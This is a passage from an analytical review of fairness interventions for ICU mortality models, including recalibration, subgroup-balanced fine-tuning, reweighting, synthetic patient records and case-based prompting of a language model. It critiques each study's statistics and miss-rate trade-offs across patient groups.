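Tan and colleagues conclude that combining new data with recalibration gives the highest gains in the best case, on average, and better results in the worst case. The worst-case claim holds only for White patients, for whom recalibration turned a loss of 3.4 points into a gain of 1.2. For patients in the "Other" category, it made the worst case almost 10 points worse, well beyond the reported margins of 2.8 and 4.4 points. The worst case for Black patients also got worse, but by less than the margins. The unweighted average of the three groups' worst cases fell from −3.6 to −5.9 points.

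The size and composition of the validation set may explain this pattern. At death rates of 5% to 10%, a validation set of 200 patients includes only 10 to 20 deaths, and most of the patients are White at nearly all of these hospitals. The correction therefore mainly fits White patients. Adding a second hospital also adds its patients to the validation set, so the correction fits the mixture instead of the hospital that will use the model.

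Tan and colleagues also conclude that choosing the right data matters more than recalibration. They support this by comparing the best hospital without recalibration to the worst hospital with it. This comparison strongly favours data selection, because picking the best hospital requires already knowing the results. The median row is more realistic for a hospital that has to choose without that knowledge. In that row, adding data without recalibration raised accuracy by 0.6 to 1.2 points, and the gains for Black and "Other" patients were well within their margins of 2.6 and 3.2 points.

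## Mitigation in ICU mortality models, judged by several measures

In 2021, Meng and colleagues published the first fairness audit of mortality models on MIMIC-IV and judged all five of their neural networks "generally fair". They compared groups by AUROC because it reflects both false positives and missed deaths, is suitable for rare outcomes and requires no decision threshold. The largest AUROC gap between groups was 0.08. Among patients with blood cancers or metastatic cancer, the largest gap was 0.11, and one model had an AUROC of 0.546 for the smallest group of these patients, barely better than guessing.

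AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so fairness interventions can change predictions without changing AUROC. If an intervention lowered the predicted risk of every Black patient without changing their order, the AUROC for Black patients would stay the same, but at a fixed threshold the model would miss more of their deaths. Later studies of interventions on MIMIC-IV and eICU therefore also reported error rates, which often led to a different conclusion.

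### Retraining the last layers on equal subgroups

Al Noman and colleagues trained a mortality model on 17,883 ICU stays from MIMIC-IV, of which 12.0% ended in death. They tested it on 4,400 other stays, with 494 deaths. The model is an LSTM that summarises each stay as 128 numbers, from which a final layer calculates the risk of death. They compared this baseline with four treatments:

- Suppression removes the protected attributes from the inputs.
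- Reweighting gives some training examples more influence than others.
- Temperature scaling improves calibration by dividing every patient's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by the same constant.
- Balanced fine-tuning, their own method, retrains the end of the network on equal numbers of patients from each subgroup.

Balanced fine-tuning starts from the trained baseline. It sorts the training patients into 30 subgroups by ethnicity, sex and insurance, and draws the same number of patients from each as there are in the smallest subgroup. It then freezes the part of the network that produces the 128 numbers, replaces the final layer with three new layers, and trains only these on the selected patients.

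The sampling ignores whether patients died, so the subgroups keep their different death rates. Earlier methods balanced groups and outcomes together, which makes it impossible to tell which of the two changes had an effect. Balancing outcomes would also have split the patients into up to 60 cells, some with hardly any deaths.

Even with 30 subgroups, the method discards most of the data. The smallest subgroup has nine patients in the test set. If it makes up the same share of the training set, it has about 37 patients there, so the balanced sample has about 1,100 patients, or 6% of the training set. About 130 of them would have died. The three new layers have almost 200,000 adjustable weights, so they could easily fit chance patterns in so few patients.

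The method nevertheless lowered false positive rates in all the insurance groups. The median rate over repeated evaluations fell from about 31% to 23% for patients on Medicare and from about 23% to 18% for the other two groups, which narrowed the largest gap from eight percentage points to five. The model still found about 80% or more of the deaths in each group.

It is less clear that balancing the subgroups caused the drop in false alarms. New layers trained on 1,100 randomly chosen patients might also have produced fewer false alarms, for example by lowering the predicted risk for everyone. Al Noman and colleagues did not include this control, so their results do not separate the effect of balancing from that of retraining.

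The study used temperature scaling as a control for calibration, but this cannot change any prediction at its 50% threshold. A risk of 50% corresponds to log-odds of zero, and temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a positive constant, which doesn't change their sign. Any difference in error rates between this treatment and the baseline would have to come from variation between runs.

### Would a different threshold rescue reweighting?

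Reweighting kept accuracy and AUROC high and brought false positive rates close to zero in every group. A researcher who looked only at false positives would therefore have chosen the reweighted model, even though it correctly predicted only about 15% to 45% of the deaths in the ethnic groups, compared with roughly 70% to 96% for the baseline and the other mitigation methods.

The high AUROC means that the reweighted model still tended to give higher risks to the patients who died, so a lower threshold would identify many of the deaths it missed. How much of the lost performance this would restore depends on how reweighting changed the scores.

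Al Noman and colleagues do not specify their weights, but a widely used formula by Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders is

weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

Reweighing makes group and outcome statistically independent in the weighted data. Suppose 20% of people belong to a minority group. The outcome occurs in 13.5% of the minority, 10% of the majority, and 10.7% of everyone. Minority members with the outcome then get a weight of 0.79, and majority members with the outcome get 1.07.

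Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, show what these weights do to a logistic regression that fits the data well and includes group membership as a feature. They shift the log-odds of everyone in a group by the same amount:

shift = log-odds of the overall base rate − log-odds of the group's base rate

In the example, the shift is −0.26 for the minority and +0.08 for the majority. Applying a 50% threshold to the shifted scores has the same effect as applying thresholds of 57% for the minority and 48% for the majority to the original scores. Reweighting is then a form of group-specific thresholding. A second set of group-specific thresholds can reverse it, but a single threshold for everyone cannot, because the groups' scores have moved in opposite directions.

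Ionescu and colleagues simulated this example 3,000 times with 10,000 people each. Before reweighting, the model missed fewer cases in the minority, because the minority's higher base rate raised its scores. Reweighting narrowed the gap in miss rates from 10.3 to 2.1 points, but the minority's miss rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. To measure how much of the narrowing came from extra misses, they calculated

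share = rise in the higher-base-rate group's miss rate / reduction in the gap

which is 6.1/8.2, or 74%. When the group with the higher base rate was the majority, the share was only 15%, since the overall base rate is always closer to that of the larger group. Accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so it revealed none of this. These are simulated people with perfectly recorded outcomes, but the minority's miss rate rose with all six types of model tested, including a neural network.

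But this mechanism can't explain the ICU result. In Al Noman and colleagues' test set, the death rate was 17.4% for patients recorded as "Other", 10.1% for White patients and 8.7% for Black patients. If the weights followed the formula for ethnicity, they would have lowered the scores of the "Other" group and raised those of White and Black patients. Instead, the model detected far fewer deaths across the ethnic groups.

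A more likely explanation is that the baseline overstates everyone's risk and the reweighted model doesn't. The baseline has a false positive rate of at least 23% and identifies at least 70% of deaths, so it must give more than 28% of patients a risk above 50%. If those risks were accurate, at least 14% of all patients would have died, but only 11.2% did. When predicted risks are more accurate, few ICU patients have a risk above 50%, so a model misses most deaths at that threshold. The benchmark model in *Peeking into a black box*, for instance, identified only a quarter of deaths.

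If this explanation is right, one lower threshold for everyone would recover most of the deaths that are no longer predicted, but it would also bring back many of the false alarms. Al Noman and colleagues did not try this. A more informative comparison would first set each model's threshold so that every model predicts death for the same share of patients, then compare the groups. They acknowledge that choosing between the treatments requires a clinically meaningful threshold or a statement of how much weight to give each kind of error.

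Thresholds can also narrow group gaps on MIMIC-IV. *A Controlled Study of Fairness Interventions for Temporal Graph Transformers* (2026) tested an LSTM and a network that represents hospital records as a graph. The study first applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve that turns scores into calibrated probabilities, and then chose a separate threshold for each subgroup. The largest gap between subgroups in the share of deaths correctly predicted fell from 20–23 percentage points to less than 3. Calibration alone left the AUROC gaps about the same or widened them.

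Thresholds adjusted for fairness need a limit on lost performance, because even a model that never predicts death has no gap in error rates between groups. In a simulation with about 13,000 MIMIC-III admissions, Irani and Hevner (2026) found in *CARE–Fair+* that optimising fairness without constraints made the model useless in practice. With constraints, adjusting the thresholds substantially reduced the disparity without undermining the detection of high-risk patients.

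### What an average for Black patients hides

After balanced fine-tuning, the model correctly predicted 80.5% of the deaths among Black patients (33 of 41). The rate was 94.4% among Black women with Medicare (17 of 18) and 40% among Black women whose insurance was neither Medicare nor Medicaid (2 of 5). The average for Black patients does not show this difference, but five deaths are too few to establish it (see the section on outcome frequency).

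The usual margin of error doesn't work for such small numbers. For 17 of 18, it gives a range of 84% to 105%. Al Noman and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which stays between 0% and 100%. For a share p of n deaths, its limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The calculation for the two subgroups is:

| | Black women, Medicare | Black women, other insurance |
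|---|---|---|
| Deaths found | 17 of 18 | 2 of 5 |
| Share found | 94.4% | 40.0% |
| Centre of the interval | 86.6% | 44.3% |
| Distance to each limit | 12.4 points | 32.6 points |
| 95% interval | 74% to 99% | 12% to 77% |

Even if the model found 80.5% of deaths on average in every subgroup, it would find two or fewer of five deaths about 5% of the time. Al Noman and colleagues list 17 subgroups with at least five deaths, so one result this poor is not surprising.

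A researcher needs roughly 60 deaths to estimate a share of about 80% to within ten points. Only three of the 30 subgroups have that many, and all three consist of White patients. A larger test set would help, but even if all 22,283 stays in the study were used for testing, Black women with other insurance would have only about 25 deaths. Researchers could use the same records more fully with cross-validation, which trains several models and tests each on a different part of the data, so that every patient is included in testing once.

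False positive rates are easier to compare because most patients survive. Among White women who survived, the model wrongly predicted death for 22.4% of those with Medicare and 15.3% of those with other insurance. Each figure is based on at least 500 survivors, and the seven-point difference has a margin of error of less than five points. Medicare mostly covers older people, so age may explain much of this difference. Among women recorded as "Other", the rates were 37.1% with Medicare and 21.1% with other insurance, a difference of 16 points with a margin of error of about 12. The combined rate for the "Other" group, 28.2%, does not show this difference.

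The ethnic group that appears worst served also depends on the measure, with White patients worst served when judged by missed deaths and the "Other" group when judged by false alarms. The model predicted only 74.7% of deaths among White patients, compared with at least 94% in the "Other" group. But it raised false alarms for 28.2% of survivors in the "Other" group, compared with 20.6% of White survivors. Both differences are consistent with the model assigning higher risks to the "Other" group, which does have a higher death rate.

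### Targeting race or sex alone

An intervention can treat all 30 subgroups together, as balanced fine-tuning does, or focus on one attribute at a time. In a 2026 preprint, Keun Young Yoon and Hyunjung Gloria Kwak targeted either race or gender in MIMIC-IV mortality models. According to Al Noman and colleagues, the preprint shows that an intervention on one attribute can change the results for the other, and that conclusions about the intervention depend on the measure. Its title describes these effects as asymmetric, so targeting race does not affect gender in the same way as targeting gender affects race.

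Other studies found similar side effects. In *A Controlled Study of Fairness Interventions for Temporal Graph Transformers*, reweighting for one attribute narrowed its gap but widened the gap for at least one other in every model. *Enhancing Multi-Attribute Fairness in Healthcare Predictive Modeling* (2025) reports that the same can happen in models that predict substance use disorder and death from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Optimising for several attributes at once gave more balanced results.

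Narrowing a gap on one attribute, such as race, can widen a gap on another, such as sex, even if nobody is worse off. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men die. The model misses 50% of deaths among Black patients of either sex, 20% among White women and 30% among White men. An intervention then lowers the threshold for Black patients until the model misses 26% of their deaths, the same as for White patients overall.

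| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths of White patients | 600 | 900 |
| Deaths of Black patients | 400 | 100 |
| Missed before the intervention | 120 + 200 = 320 | 270 + 50 = 320 |
| Missed after the intervention | 120 + 104 = 224 | 270 + 26 = 296 |

The racial gap disappears, but a gap of 7.2 points opens between women and men, whose miss rates were equal before. The model now misses fewer deaths in both sexes, but women benefit more because a larger share of the women who died were Black. The new gap is a reason to reject the intervention if one objects to the difference itself, but not if one objects only to someone being served worse than before. A hospital would also have to consider the extra false alarms among Black patients, which the example leaves out.

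### Synthetic patients

Balanced fine-tuning equalises subgroups by removing patients from the data. FairPlay, the method Theodorou, Danek and colleagues (2025) present in *Improving medical machine learning models with generative balancing for equity and excellence*, adds artificial patients instead. It needs no data from other hospitals, which had inconsistent effects on racial groups in experiments by Tan and colleagues.

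FairPlay uses HALO, a language model that generates health records instead of text. HALO learns which diagnoses and laboratory results tend to occur together in patients of a given group and outcome. FairPlay then counts the real patients in each combination of group and outcome, such as women who died, and gives each smaller combination enough artificial records to match the largest. An ordinary model then trains on the real and artificial records together.

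Theodorou and colleagues tested five types of model on 164,864 patient records from eICU and 190,252 from MIMIC-IV. The MIMIC-IV figure is almost three times the number of ICU patients in the newest version of that database, so most of these patients cannot have been in intensive care. The inputs include diagnoses and laboratory results from the whole hospital stay, so these models, unlike most of the other ICU models, don't forecast death from the first day's data.

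The main measure was the F1 score, which combines the share of deaths found with the share of death predictions that are correct:

F1 = 2 × deaths found / (2 × deaths found + false alarms + missed deaths)

When FairPlay balanced only deaths and survivals, average F1 rose from 0.376 to 0.457 on eICU and from 0.296 to 0.329 on MIMIC-IV. When it also balanced groups, the overall improvement was similar, and F1 rose in every group.

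AUROC did not improve, so the models did not get better at ranking patients by risk. F1 can still rise because it depends on the threshold, and balancing deaths and survivals has much the same effect as lowering the threshold. This also happened in the minimax ICU experiment, where the error rates imply a similar gain in F1, from 0.34 with ordinary training to 0.41 with rebalancing.

A lower threshold on the original model might therefore have achieved much of the same gain. Theodorou and colleagues say FairPlay has the advantage of making threshold tuning unnecessary, but they did not compare FairPlay with threshold tuning. On eICU, discarding survivors until the outcomes were balanced raised F1 to 0.442, achieving four-fifths of FairPlay's gain. On MIMIC-IV, the same method lowered F1 to 0.109, while FairPlay still raised it. Adding artificial records thus works clearly better than discarding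 or duplicating real ones when a dataset has thousands of variables.

Theodorou and colleagues measured fairness with two statistics. The F1 ratio is the minority groups' F1 divided by the majority's, so 1 means equality. The Theil index measures the spread of F1 across groups and is 0 if all groups have the same score.

| Database and attribute | F1 ratio, original | F1 ratio, FairPlay | Theil index, original | Theil index, FairPlay |
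|---|---|---|---|---|
| eICU, age | 0.772 | 1.038 | 0.0137 | 0.0026 |
| eICU, sex | 0.971 | 0.991 | 0.1566 | 0.0519 |
| MIMIC-IV, race | 1.217 | 1.197 | 0.0106 | 0.0105 |
| MIMIC-IV, insurance | 0.907 | 0.923 | 0.0015 | 0.0011 |

Every figure moved in the right direction, which they describe as a universal improvement, but only the change for age is large on both measures. For race, the Theil index fell by about 1%, and the minority groups had a higher F1 than White patients both before and after mitigation. The sex comparison includes a tiny group of patients whose sex is recorded as other or unknown, which makes the Theil index for sex unreliable.

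An F1 gap between groups is also an unreliable sign of unfairness, because F1 depends on the death rate. Suppose a model misses 30% of deaths and has a false positive rate of 10% in each of two groups. If 5% of the first group and 15% of the second die, the F1 scores are 0.39 and 0.62, although equalized odds holds exactly. A method that equalized F1 here would have to make the error rates unequal.

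A bad model can also score well on both statistics. Duplicating records of the smaller groups gave the lowest Theil index of any method for insurance on MIMIC-IV, 0.0004. Duplicating records to balance outcomes alone cut the average F1 on that database from 0.296 to 0.130. *FairLLaVA* (2026) reports the same problem in chest X-ray interpretation, where several general-purpose models had small group gaps because they performed poorly for everyone.

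### Showing a language model its past mistakes

General-purpose language models can predict death from a written summary of a patient's data, without training on ICU records. In *Improving Fairness of Large Language Model–Based ICU Mortality Prediction via Case-Based Prompting*, Zhang, Long and colleagues (2025) tried to make one such model, Qwen3-32B, fairer by changing only its prompt. They used first-day data from 45,153 MIMIC-IV patients. The test set included 13,546 of these patients, 14.5% of whom died in hospital.

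Their method, case-based prompting, shows the model a similar patient whom it had previously misjudged:

1. Run the model on the training patients and collect its errors. The final collection has about 400 cases, with two false alarms for every missed death.
2. Change one demographic attribute in a case, such as race, and leave everything else the same. If GPT-4 finds that the prediction changes substantially, flag the case as possibly biased.
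3. For each new patient, look for cases of similar age, sex and race, and pick the one with the most similar clinical measurements.
4. Add that case and its true outcome to the prompt. If no case is similar enough, which happens for about 30% of patients, use the prompt without one.

Zhang and colleagues compared case-based prompting with a basic prompt, a prompt that told the model not to use age, sex or ethnicity, and a prompt that also asked it to reason step by step through the clinical evidence. Case-based prompting raised the AUROC from 0.806 to 0.873, about the same as the 0.866 of XGBoost, a conventional model trained on the same data. The largest AUROC gap between groups fell from 0.07 to 0.03. Zhang and colleagues count a gap above 0.05 as bias, so the 0.08 gap in the 2021 audit would count as bias by their standard.

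The miss rates show how the gaps closed:

| Patients | Basic prompt | Told to ignore demographics | Step-by-step reasoning | Case-based prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30.6% | 33.6% | 24.2% | 25.9% |
| Women | 22.3% | 26.7% | 20.7% | 25.6% |
| White | 25.1% | 30.9% | 22.1% | 25.3% |
| Black | 19.3% | 23.5% | 17.5% | 24.8% |
| Asian | 24.3% | 27.8% | 21.7% | 22.2% |
| Other | 33.6% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 27.5% |
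| Aged 18 to 59 | 14.3% | 19.1% | 11.9% | 17.0% |
| Aged 60 or older | 32.3% | 35.5% | 27.2% | 29.6% |

Case-based prompting reduced the gap in miss rates between men and women from 8.3 points to 0.3. The miss rate fell by 4.7 points for men and rose by 3.3 for women, so by the formula from Ionescu and colleagues, 41% of the narrowing came from missing more women's deaths. Assuming men and women died at the same rate, the model missed about 51 fewer deaths among men and 29 more among women in the test set. The remaining gap has a margin of error of about four points, so it does not show that the model now treats the sexes almost identically.

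The gap in miss rate between White and Black patients fell from 5.8 points to 0.5 because the rate for Black patients rose by 5.5 points. The rate for White patients also rose slightly, so neither group benefited. Patients in the "Other" category did benefit, as their miss rate fell by 6.1 points. The figures for Asian patients are too uncertain to interpret, because the test set includes only 154 of them, with probably about 22 deaths.

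Telling the model to ignore demographics made it miss more deaths in every group except "Other" and widened the gap between White and Black patients. Case-based prompting, by contrast, matches cases partly by race. In one published example, the model lowered its estimate of a 57-year-old Asian man's risk of death from 55% to 45%. The stated reason was a tendency to overestimate risk in similar non-white patients. This adjustment resembles a group-specific threshold, but its size varies by patient and nobody sets it explicitly.

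In the table, step-by-step reasoning missed fewer deaths than case-based prompting in all eight groups, although most of its gaps were larger. The study's overall results contradict this, with miss rates of 15.0% for case-based prompting and 36.8% for step-by-step reasoning. An overall miss rate has to lie between the rates for men and women, and neither of these does. For the other two prompts, the overall and group figures agree. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the study cannot establish which of the two prompts misses fewer deaths.

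Zhang and colleagues report an F1 of 0.474 for XGBoost and 0.525 for case-based prompting of a language model. But XGBoost's published miss rate and false positive rate imply that about 45% of its death predictions were correct, not 33% as reported, and that its F1 was about 0.55. XGBoost was also better calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.084 compared with 0.100. On this evidence, a hospital that can train a conventional model has little reason to prefer the language model.

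### When closing a gap this way is an improvement

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that many fairness measures encourage levelling down, because they count a smaller gap as an improvement even if every group is worse off. This happened in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026), a study of treatment for opioid addiction, where adjusting thresholds sometimes narrowed the gap between Black and White patients while raising the false positive rates of both.

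*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests requiring equal benefit only as long as no group ends up worse off than it would be without the requirement. Case-based prompting fails this test on miss rates, because the model misses more deaths among women, Black patients and younger patients than it does with the basic prompt. FairPlay passes if benefit is measured by F1. Minimax training uses a weaker test, because it allows losses for better-served groups if this reduces error for the worst-served group.

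The strict rule can be too strict when staff have limited time. Suppose a team can review only 100 patients a day, and a model selects the 100 with the highest predicted risk. Any change that adds men to the list removes women from it. Finding more of the men who are dying may then mean missing some women who are dying, which could be worthwhile if it reduces total missed deaths. By the estimate above, case-based prompting reduced that total by about 22.

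This defence fails if an alarm for one patient takes nothing away from another. Missing more deaths among Black patients then helps nobody, and a hospital could use the new prompt for the groups that benefit and keep the old one for the rest. No group's miss rate would rise, but some gaps would remain or widen. The hospital would also be openly choosing a prompt by race or sex, which raises the same objections as group-specific thresholds.

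A higher miss rate can also be a side effect of correcting an error. The patient data in Zhang and colleagues' study include SOFA and APACHE scores, and other versions of these scores overestimate the risk of Black patients. With the basic prompt, the model missed fewer deaths among Black patients than in any other racial group, as one would expect if it overestimated their risk. Removing the overestimate would raise their miss rate, but it would also reduce false alarms among Black survivors and make the predictions more suitable for comparing hospitals. Zhang and colleagues compared the groups by AUROC and miss rate, neither of which can distinguish such a correction from a loss of accuracy. Making that distinction would require each group's false positive rate and calibration before and after the change.
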